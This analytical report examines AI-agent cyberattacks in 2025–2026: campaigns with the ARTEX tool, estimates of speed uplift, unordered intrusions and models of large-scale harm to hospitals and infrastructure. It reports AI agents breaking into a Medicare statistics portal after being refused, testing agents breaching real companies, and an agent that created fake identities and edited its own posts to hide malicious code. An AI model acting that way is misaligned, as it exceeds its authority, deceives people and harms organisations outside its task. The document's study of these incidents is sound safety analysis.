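| Case | Who chose the targets | Who got in first | Who decided what to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, 2025 | People | Mostly Claude, after people approved the attack | Claude for routine steps, people for the main ones |
| Taiwan | Not established, presumably people | Agents in Dream's account, a mixture in the ministry's | Agents changed route when blocked |
| South Korean banks | One person | ARTEX agents | Not reported |
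| ConnectWise | Storm-0940 | Unknown | Not reported in detail |
| Vapor Panda | People | Agents, at least once with keys from the operator | Agents, with a person at decision points |
| Operation Snowball | A person | Apparently the agent | Mostly the agent |
| CyberStrikeAI | People | People, by hand | The model chose commands, people set the tasks |

There is no good evidence in any of these cases that an agent picked its own victim. People supplied things that the agents might not have been able to get for themselves, such as the Greek keys. People mattered less in the middle of an intrusion, where the agents chose most of the individual steps.

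The table omits some attacks on public bodies because too little is known about them. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups* reports that the European Commission took its staff platform and a medical reimbursement system offline after an attack with ARTEX, and that the attackers who stole data from the CIA and two other American intelligence agencies apparently used the same tool. The article gets the date of ARTEX's release wrong by a year and doesn't explain what the agents did, so it is weak evidence about AI's role in either case.

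### How much did AI add?

So far, the evidence on uplift, or what AI adds to an attacker's results, is mostly about speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that a person typing enters up to 40 commands an hour, while attackers with ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In several cases, Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Microsoft also saw an agent go from searching public code for exposed credentials to taking data from a company's store of secrets in five minutes.

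These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the agents achieved with each command. An agent that issues 1,500 commands an hour makes faster progress than a person who issues 40 only if more than about one in 38 of its commands is as useful as one of the person's. Sometimes far fewer are useful. For example, Storm-0940's password guessing was the fastest activity in its campaign but produced nothing.

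Skilled people can also be fast. CrowdStrike found that criminals in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to get from the first machine to a second, and 51 seconds in the quickest case. Microsoft saw the ransomware gang Storm-1175 finish some attacks in a day. None of these figures measures the same thing as Storm-0940's three hours. A fair test would compare real intrusions by similar attackers against similar targets, with and without AI, and count failures too, but nobody has published one.

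CrowdStrike had already watched Vapor Panda for five years, so the group's activity before and after 17 October is the closest thing to a comparison. After the group began using ARTEX, it added drug makers and the semiconductor, nuclear and defence industries to its usual targets. CrowdStrike, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, thinks one operator can probably attack "more targets at once than would be feasible through manual operations". That is plausible, but CrowdStrike has not published how many organisations the group attacked in a typical 11-day period before 17 October, and the group might also have received new orders.

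Cost would not have held Vapor Panda back. In one intrusion, its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the limit in AISI's longest tests. At the rates AISI's runs imply, that many tokens would cost roughly $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates are rough because the price depends on the model and on how much text the agents reread, but a spying agency or a criminal gang could easily afford either amount.

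CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by people using AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. Part of that rise may be due to better detection, because investigators had by then learned what traces ARTEX leaves.

There is less evidence that AI gives attackers skills they didn't have. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out complex attacks, and the South Korean bank thefts may be an example. But Vapor Panda was already a sophisticated group, and Microsoft says the groups it has named used ARTEX "to accelerate their existing workflows". Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, told iTnews that attackers still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems.

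Rohit Nambiar, who co-wrote Google's report on ARTEX, called the attackers he had studied "unsophisticated skids", slang for people who use hacking tools they couldn't have made. He also said that Google had no evidence of fully autonomous hacking. Meyers, by contrast, stresses that the agents let an attacker use existing methods on far more targets at once.

Both can be right, but Meyers's point matters more for hospitals and councils. If one operator can manage 20 intrusions, the attack on any one hospital may get only a few minutes of human attention a day, and calling it "directed" will not make it easier to stop. The attackers' lack of skill is not reassuring either if they can still get into banks. Full autonomy would matter more if a shortage of operators began to limit the number of attacks, or if agents started intrusions that nobody had ordered.

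The agents' speed also makes them easier to detect. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of requests and rapid retries stand out in a network's logs, according to Help Net Security. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warns that future ones may not. Operators can already reduce the risk of detection somewhat. Vapor Panda's transcripts include an instruction for the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software.

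## Real intrusions that no one ordered

The people who used ARTEX meant to break into their targets, but nobody had asked the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 to break into anything. Other AI agents also attacked real organisations without orders that summer, mostly during hacking tests. These intrusions are the best real-world evidence on propensity, or what an agent tends to do unasked.

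### The Medicare portal

According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was running as part of training and evaluation, without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models normally have.

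Information Age built a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which publishes national health statistics. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June (still 18 June in California), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal that researchers and academics use to look up totals.

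When the portal refused some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way to "scale the fence", as Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles put it, according to Information Age. A human researcher might have given up or written to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI later described the flaw in general terms. The server would carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page without requiring an account or password.

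This kind of flaw is serious because it lets a visitor do much more than read pages. But the portal was outdated, and old systems are often easy to break into, so the case is better evidence of what the agent would do than of how skilled it was.

Besides reading program files and writing its small test file, the agent read settings, listed other files and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed any patient's records. This is more credible than most such statements because officials say the portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. For comparison, a 2024 attack on the Australian prescription service MediSecure exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail.

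OpenAI first told Services Australia, in an email on 10 September, that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later it said the model had accessed internal files, source code and credentials, Anews reports. The change matters because an intruder can sometimes use a credential to get into other systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network, so "entry" still seems the right description. But a company that reports no evidence in its first notification may not have finished investigating.

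The government's first account also seems to have understated what the agent did. Ministers had described its contacts with three other public bodies as normal, but according to the later timeline, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Institute of Health and Welfare. The others were the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. OpenAI says its models did not access individual crime records, medical records or identifiable survey responses at any of these bodies, but in its apology it referred to unauthorised access to "websites", in the plural.

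### Ninety-seven days

Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but nobody there is known to have noticed the intrusion. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed it. OpenAI found the intrusion only because it was searching old training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour after its agents attacked another company in July.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
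|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency tells Australia's national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
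| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address the public uses to report possible flaws. The security team checks that inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the message. The team then took four more days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw.

The 29 days between 12 August and 10 September are the hardest to excuse. During that time OpenAI presumably knew that outsiders could run commands on a government server, while the server's owner did not. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, and a prompt warning would have protected the portal.

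In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. It said it had added network restrictions and monitoring, and promised technical help to the affected agencies. At a parliamentary committee hearing on 6 October, the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

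It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. The government set up a taskforce to examine this and other matters. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that government sources thought early on that an offence was unlikely. That may be because hacking offences often require someone to have intended the access. If so, existing law is poorly suited to intrusions that nobody ordered.

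The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, which the law firm Piper Alderman summarises in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). They include clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity to penalise it, although they could still investigate independently. This would remove one reason for a company to withhold information. The recommendations are not law, and the government plans to legislate in 2027.

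A reporting deadline would have fixed only part of the delay at OpenAI. If the company had been required to notify the victim within three days of documenting an intrusion, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September, 26 days sooner. But the agent's work would still have gone unnoticed for the first 54 days, because a deadline can't start until somebody knows about the intrusion. Shortening that period requires monitoring the agents while they work.

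### Agents that were supposed to hack something else

The attack that prompted OpenAI's review took place between 11 and 13 July. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

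An independent investigation by METR, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. Either way, the attack on a real company served the task OpenAI had given them.

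At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during hacking tests that the company had misconfigured. The earliest case dated from April. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

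OpenAI also disclosed in September that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. Probing a website falls well short of entering it, and search engines and security companies routinely examine public sites. How serious these cases are depends on what the agents tried and whether any of it worked.

AISI had an incident of its own, which it describes with unusual openness in its *Incident Report*. In late July, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times on two simulated networks, using seven models. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous uses of a model.

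In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run files it sent them.

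None of the serious attempts worked. A maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

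| Case | Task given | Was attacking part of it? | Safeguards | Access reached | Harm found | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Find a spending figure | No | Fewer than in public models | Entry | Non-public files and credentials accessed, no patient records | OpenAI, within 54 days |
| Hugging Face, July | Hacking test | Yes, but not against Hugging Face | – | At least entry | Break-in at a real company | Hugging Face disclosed it within days, and OpenAI then traced it to its agents |
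| Anthropic's tests, from April | Hacking tests | Yes, but not against real organisations | – | At least entry | Three organisations breached, malicious package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July |
| AISI's test, July | Hacking test | Yes, on a simulated network | Classifiers off | None confirmed | None | AISI, after three days |

### Were the tests to blame?

One explanation for these cases is that an agent pursuing a goal tries another route when the direct one is blocked, and does not reliably distinguish a technical problem, such as a broken link, from a refusal it ought to respect. If so, intrusions will become more common as agents get better at finding other routes, even when no one has asked them to hack.

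The other explanation is that the testers made mistakes. In three of the four cases in the table, people had told the agents to hack something and had failed to keep them away from the real internet. An agent told to break into an imaginary company may have no good way to tell that the next server belongs to a real one. If testers' mistakes fully explain the intrusions, better-built tests would stop most of them, and the intrusions would be weak evidence of how agents behave when doing ordinary work.

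AISI's report contains evidence for both. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards "more transgressive" solutions. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. But agents also went outside the scope of the test in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

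The fake identities show that the agent could deceive people without anyone suggesting it. But it may not have been treating those people as real, since a player in a hacking game might invent identities too. AISI says it has mixed evidence on when the agent recognised that it was acting in the real world.

The Medicare case is harder to blame on the tests. Nobody had told the agent to hack anything, and a question about skin medicines does not sound like the start of a hacking game. OpenAI's set-up explains why the agent could reach the portal and why it lacked some safeguards, but not why it responded to a refusal by looking for a flaw.

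Released models may be less likely to behave this way. The agent was an experimental model in training or evaluation, and training can teach bad habits. A model that gets credit for a correct answer, however it found it, will learn to get around refusals whenever that works. The agent may also have learned this from hacking exercises, where the goal is to get past refusals. Developers could correct such habits before release, and the public versions have safeguards that this model lacked. When AISI published its report, it saw no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

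Both explanations can be true. The companies' mistakes made it possible for the agents to reach real systems, and the agents' own tendencies determined what they did with that opportunity. There is fairly strong evidence that some recent models, without their usual safeguards, will sometimes break into a system that keeps them from getting an answer. There is much less evidence that the products people use will do the same.

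Researchers could test this directly by giving a released model, with its safeguards on, thousands of ordinary research questions whose answers are behind simulated websites that refuse access and have a known flaw. They would then count how often the model stopped and how often it broke in. The hacking tests can't measure these rates because the agents in them already have permission to attack something.

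The distinction matters less to the owner of a target, because an internal model reaches a public website over the same internet as everyone else. If the old portal hadn't had the flaw, the agent would have had to stop or find another site.

### What a test can predict

In AISI's July test, 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) went wrong, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other one, out of 35 (about 3%). None of the other five models' 44 runs went wrong.

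Even the 21% is uncertain, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. If that first agent had stayed within the rules, several of the other runs might have gone normally.

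AISI has also measured this kind of behaviour in a fully simulated environment, where an agent can't affect anyone real. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

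If AISI ran both models equally often, the smallest number of runs that gives both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by the other model. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only 48 runs, Astra's true rate could be from about 18% to 43%.

It would be easy to read these results as showing that Astra is nearly five times as inclined to break the rules. However, they count completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as propensity:

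share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models had attempted the attack in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, the results would almost exactly match AISI's, even though the two models were equally inclined to attack. Researchers would need to count attempts as well as successes to tell whether newer models are more inclined to exceed their orders. For a possible victim, the share of runs in which an attack succeeds is more useful, since failed attempts do less damage.

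At a rate of 29.2%, a company that gives Astra a similar hacking task, without classifiers and with a similar way out, should expect trouble within the first few runs. The figure doesn't mean that 29% of Astra agents will attack a supplier when asked to book a flight or look up a hospital's waiting times. Those tasks don't begin with an order to hack, the public version has its classifiers on, and most websites won't refuse the request in the first place.

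The rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, perhaps too low for tests of this size to detect. Even if none of AISI's 122 runs had gone wrong, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.5%. A tiny rate can still matter across enough runs, and OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. If one run in 100 million ended in a real intrusion, two billion runs would produce 20 intrusions. A developer could find them only by monitoring its agents or searching the records afterwards.

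## How access becomes large-scale harm

Twenty intrusions like the one at the Medicare portal would do little harm, because nobody's treatment or pension depended on that machine. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that an intruder who controls a network can hurt people on a large scale. Hospitals, payment systems and ministries have all failed before, through attacks and accidents, so most of the evidence on this premise doesn't involve AI.

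### What counts as large-scale

The harm from losing a service depends on how many people need it during the outage, how long the outage lasts, and whether they can get the service elsewhere. One workable definition of large-scale harm is that at least 100,000 people go without something they need for longer than any substitute can cover. The threshold is arbitrary, but without one almost any outage could qualify.

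The October 2026 closure of the University of New Mexico's trauma centre fell well short of large-scale harm. The whole state relies on the centre, but few people needed it that afternoon, other hospitals took patients, and it reopened the same day. The 2022 outage at Costa Rica's finance ministry did cause large-scale harm, because its systems were down for two months and importers and taxpayers couldn't switch to another ministry.

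A data breach does a different kind of harm from an outage, since nobody loses a service. Most people whose records are stolen never notice, but a few suffer fraud or blackmail, perhaps years later. A patient can't change a leaked diagnosis the way she can change a password, so the exposure is permanent. A week without emergency care affects far fewer people, but some of them may die, and most of the danger passes once care resumes. A breach of ten million records isn't necessarily worse than an outage that leaves 10,000 people without an ambulance, so it makes no sense to rank the two by the number of people affected.

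### Twenty hospitals

An attacker can cause large-scale disruption by breaking into many organisations at about the same time, or by breaking into something they all depend on. Suppose a region has 20 hospitals with separate systems, and each has a 5% chance of failing each year, independently of the others. On average, one hospital fails per year (20 × 0.05). Now suppose that all 20 depend on one supplier, which has a 5% chance each year of failing and taking them all down. The average is still one, but there is now a 5% chance each year that all 20 fail together, which would almost never happen if their systems were separate.

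| Hospitals that fail | Separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 95% |
| 1 to 4 | 64% | 0% |
| 5 to 19 | 0.3% | 0% |
| All 20 | about 1 in 10²⁶ | 5% |

When one hospital fails, the other 19 can take its patients. The American study of ransomware deaths found no significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals, which suggests that they usually cope. Ambulances lose that option if all 20 fail at once. If losing a hospital does three times as much harm when its neighbours are also down, sharing a supplier triples the expected harm.

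Sharing a supplier can still be the right choice. A large company can probably afford better security than a 25-bed hospital. If sharing cuts the yearly chance of failure from 5% to 1%, expected harm is about 40% lower than with separate systems, even if each closure does three times as much harm. The hospitals would be safer in most years but much worse off in the one year out of a hundred when the supplier fails.

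Real hospitals are between the two cases. They run their own networks, but they use the same Java software and buy scanners from the same few makers. One attacker might also go after all of them. If AI agents gave that attacker a 30% chance at each hospital, the average number of hospitals lost would rise to six, which would cause serious harm if they all closed on the same weekend. The chance of losing all 20 would still be only about one in 29 billion.

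Many organisations can come to share the same AI product. Thapa and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the data, models or services behind such a product can create "common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations". They imagine an electricity company whose AI assistant consults technical documents. An attacker tampers with one of those documents, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action to an operator who is short of time.

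### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. It processed 15 billion transactions a year and affected one in three patients, according to SC Media's *Change Healthcare incident caused by compromised Citrix credentials*. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told the Senate that the criminals who attacked Change Healthcare in 2024 used compromised credentials to log in to a remote-access portal on 12 February (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024).

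The criminals logged in through a Change Healthcare portal that did not require a second proof of identity. According to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024), UnitedHealth required one throughout the company, and Change's own experts had published advice on the need for good security. The criminals moved through the network and copied data, then encrypted Change's systems nine days after logging in.

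Change Healthcare didn't yet know how the attackers had got in, so it disconnected its data centres and shut down many of its systems. Andrew Witty, chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, said there was no evidence that the attack had spread to any other organisation's network. Hospitals whose own systems hadn't been breached still couldn't get paid, because their insurance claims had to go through Change.

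Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some small medical practices struggled to pay their staff. The pharmacy network recovered first, and by 7 March, 15 days after the encryption, 99% of the pharmacies that used it could process claims again. Medical claims across the country were near normal by 1 May, ten weeks after the attack, partly because doctors and hospitals had moved to Change's competitors. Change's own payment processing was then still at 86% of its earlier level. It normally handled only about 6% of American healthcare payments, which helps explain why competitors could take over some of the work.

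Experts from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several security companies helped rebuild the network. They replaced thousands of laptops and did work in weeks that Witty said would normally have taken many months. According to HHS (2024), the US health department, a White House adviser said in March that many insurers and healthcare providers would want an outside company to certify Change's security before they reconnected.

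Most of the patients still got care, because their doctors received loans and early payments. *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that UnitedHealth lent providers $9.03 billion in 2024, of which they had repaid $4.5 billion by the end of the year. The US government also paid providers early for Medicare patients. CMS (2024), the agency that runs Medicare, reports that it advanced more than $2.55 billion to hospitals and similar institutions and $717 million to doctors and equipment suppliers, and had recovered over 96% of the money by mid-June.

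The government had less power over private insurers. HFMA's *The federal policy response to the Change Healthcare cyberattack* (2024) reports that two departments wrote to insurers on 10 March to ask them to advance money too, and that the health department's civil rights office, which enforces medical privacy, opened an investigation into UnitedHealth. Hospitals wanted the government to do more, and the head of one hospital federation said that the attack was disrupting patient care and that "more must be done", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Feds respond to Change Healthcare cyberattack; hospitals find it lacking*. The Medicare advances began in early March, roughly two weeks after the attack, a long wait for a small practice with no income.

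The Change Healthcare attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion in 2024, including $2.2 billion for the direct response. The company had first expected $1.6 billion, Healthcare Dive reports. These figures exclude what doctors and hospitals lost. The stolen files covered about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, according to PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*. Practices were still dealing with financial and legal effects in June 2026, according to an update that month to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Change Healthcare cyberattack and outage* (2024).

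The attack, which started with one login, therefore did large-scale harm of both kinds. Nothing suggests that the criminals used AI, but AISI's tests suggest that an AI agent might have done the middle part of it faster, at least on a network with no staff defending it.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security software needs deep access to a computer to stop malware, so a mistake in the software can crash the computer. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to hospitals, banks and airlines. Some hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The outage has been called the "largest IT outage in history" (Skores, 2025, *IT outages are plaguing air travel. Here's what to know*).

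CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to delete a file by hand on each one. By 25 July, six days later, CrowdStrike said more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online.

The recovery from the CrowdStrike failure was close to the best possible for a failure of that size. Everyone soon knew the cause, the data were intact, and nobody was trying to break the machines again. An attacker in CrowdStrike's position could have erased the data. Change Healthcare needed 15 days to restore its pharmacy network alone, so an attack as wide as the CrowdStrike failure would probably take weeks or months to repair. The outage is some evidence against the more extreme predictions, because millions of important machines stopped at once and most services still coped over the next few days.

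### Accident or attack?

Several large American systems failed within six days in November 2026. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Series of recent outages, disruptions concerning Georgians* list the dates and the causes that companies and officials gave.

| Date | What failed | Duration | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 email and other services | nearly 24 hours | A software defect, more traffic and fewer servers |
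| 13 November | Air traffic control communications | 4 hours 45 minutes | A flood of data after work on a router |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase transactions | most of a day | A faulty software release |
| 16 November | United Airlines | over 90 minutes | A technical fault, not explained further |
| 17 November | The NSA's classified internal network | temporary, length not given | Maintenance and patching |

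The air traffic failure did the most damage. It affected 17 of the country's 22 main control centres and grounded planes nationwide. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stoppage.

UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) describes an online rumour that hackers would empty bank accounts and shut down the internet on 17 November. Financial Express reports that on that day Apple's payment service also failed, the US government warned about Java4Shell, and the Norwegian oil company Equinor said it was the target of a cyber attack. As far as anyone knows, the attack on Equinor was real and came amid a run of accidents, though someone following the news could easily have seen a pattern.

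Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the same day that there was "zero evidence" of an attack or of any link between the American failures. The Rio Times' *Rubio Sees No Evidence of US Outage Hack* (2026) notes that no published investigation had yet tested the official explanations. WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Senator Mark Warner, of the opposing party, also saw no sign of an attack.

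Clayton and Warner suggested that the failures might have a common cause. AI finds flaws faster, so organisations have to patch in a hurry, and hurried changes break things. This fits the NSA's outage, but there is little evidence that it explains the others. Microsoft blamed a defect from July, and the air traffic failure began with a contractor replacing old copper cable.

Officials took much longer to find the cause of the air traffic failure than to deny an attack. Two days after the failure, they had seen no sign of an attack but did not know the root cause (MeriTalk, *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). On 30 November the contractor, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router, while a router maker said its device had worked as the installer configured it (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). On 1 December the head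 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told Congress that a technician had run into a faulty fibre line while making a change and had forced the change through (Texas Public Radio, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). On 2 December, 19 days after the failure, the transportation secretary said L3Harris still hadn't given his department the logs (AVweb, *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*).

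The officials were probably right that it was an accident, since the flood stopped when L3Harris blocked two sites where it had replaced equipment. But an intruder with administrative control could have made the same change to the same router, and controllers would have seen the same loss of radar. "No indication of a cyberattack" therefore means only that nobody has found an intruder so far.

People can also mistake an accident for an attack. In January 2023, a computer failure stopped flight departures across the United States. Many people feared an attack, but contract workers had accidentally deleted some files. If a government made that mistake during a crisis, it might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios that he worries about AI systems both carrying out attacks and detecting them, because leaders might trust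 an AI system's assessment enough to "push the Big Red Button".

### Why control might not lead to catastrophe

Most intruders don't want a catastrophe. The hackers who attacked Change Healthcare reportedly received a $22 million ransom, while the damage cost its owner, UnitedHealth, about 140 times as much. The extra damage was no use to the hackers and mainly drew the FBI's attention. States sometimes have better reasons to cause serious damage, but they also have more to lose. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, said that the United States would respond to such an attack, and not necessarily by hacking. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, expects even a very large attack to hit only a few targets or one industry, because an attacker would have no good reason to use up its best methods on everything.

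People also find ways to work without their computers. In December 2015 intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within about six hours. When American air traffic control failed in November 2026, some radio and radar still worked, and all roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. But such fallbacks become harder to sustain over time. Nurses at a medical centre in Mississippi managed with paper for nine days, but the centre had closed its clinics and cancelled elective procedures.

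An organisation with good backups can rebuild its systems without paying a ransom. Backups help only if the intruder can't reach them, and ransomware gangs often try to destroy them first. A hospital that keeps a backup offline and has practised restoring it should lose days of work, while one whose only backup is on the same network may lose all its data.

Physical damage is harder to cause than an outage. An intruder who wants to wreck a pump has to know which controller runs it, what pressure it can stand, and which mechanical safety devices protect it. These details differ from site to site, and some may exist only on paper. The intruders in Ukraine spent months inside the electricity companies' networks and still mostly just switched things off. One model completed a simulated industrial attack in AISI's tests, but this is weak evidence that it could damage a particular waterworks. Agents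 could help intruders more by reading stolen manuals and diagrams, which Volt Typhoon has already collected.

These are good reasons to expect most intrusions to end well short of catastrophe. They are weaker when the intruder is an AI agent acting without orders, or when one attacker can carry out hundreds of intrusions.

### Agents without a motive, attacks without a crew

A criminal may stop once he has the money, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was not seeking a ransom, and the threat of prison could not deter it. Deterrence can still work on the company that runs an agent, but only if the company knows what the agent is doing, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what this one had done.

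An agent that isn't after money has no obvious reason to shut down a hospital either. The greater danger is probably that it breaks something while trying to finish an ordinary task. The technician in Arkansas meant no harm. He was trying to finish a job when he forced through a change that the router had rejected, and flights stopped across the country. Some AI agents have also kept going after a system blocked them. If one of them had similar access to a hospital's network, it could cause an outage even if nobody intended harm.

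Automation also weakens Mandia's argument about cost. Attackers have to be careful with a secret flaw because using it widely exposes it, but they can use old passwords and unpatched software against everyone. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's test cost $168. At that price, attacking 1,000 networks would cost $168,000, less than 1% of the ransom that Change's attackers reportedly received. Some of those attempts would fail, and a real network might take more work. Ransomware gangs are also limited in how many victims they can handle because they need people to negotiate, but attackers who only want to cause disruption don't need negotiators.

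Many attacks at once would also slow recovery, because the victims would all need the same limited pool of experts. Some of the world's largest technology companies sent experts to help Change. Suppose a country has ten teams that can each rebuild a hospital's network in two weeks. If one hospital is attacked, it is back in two weeks. If 200 fail on the same weekend, the last one waits 40 weeks, even if the intrusions were otherwise unrelated.

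### What former officials expect

In February 2026 Axios asked seven former officials and security experts what a major attack with AI would look like. Several pointed to water and electricity. They tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, was particularly worried about healthcare, because someone could already ask an AI model to pick out vulnerable hospitals and then try to knock them offline. Some others thought a series of smaller attacks could be as dangerous as one big one.

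Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, was the most certain. He said that an attack on an unprecedented scale was assured, perhaps in one year or in five, and named Russia as a possible culprit. Nobody gave a probability, and people who have spent their careers preparing for attacks may be more inclined than others to expect them. Their answers are more useful as a list of what to protect than as a forecast. They answered before the summer's undirected intrusions, which make the worry about accidents seem better founded.

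None of the better-documented attacks with AI agents seems to have caused disruption on this scale. The attackers in Taiwan and South Korea took data, and Vapor Panda's aim was spying. ConnectWise suspended three services after attackers stole its credentials, but its customers' existing backups survived. An FBI official saw no apparent link between the misuse of ARTEX and the November outages, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. An earlier case could have gone unrecognised, since victims like the University of Mississippi Medical Center haven't published what their investigators found. The widest disruption clearly linked to AI so far came from defenders. Governments, hospitals and a bank took their own websites offline as a precaution after researchers identified flaws in PHP with the help of AI.

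## Whether defenders keep up

If defenders regularly have to take their services offline because they can't patch them quickly enough, the fifth premise holds, and defences will not stop enough AI-driven intrusions in time. But defenders can use AI too, and some have had early access to the strongest models since April.

### Who has the advantage?

Defenders start with better information. A software maker has the source code and can search it for flaws to fix before release. A hospital can map its own network, while an intruder has to work out the layout starting from a single machine. Defenders can also attack their own systems as often as they like without anyone shutting them out.

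Attackers need only one way in. Suppose Northmere General, the invented hospital, has 50 weaknesses that an outsider could use, and a 95% chance of fixing each one in time, independently of the others. The chance that it fixes all of them is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

On average, two or three weaknesses stay open. Northmere has done well by the standards of its sector, but an AI agent that checks everything will probably still find a way in.

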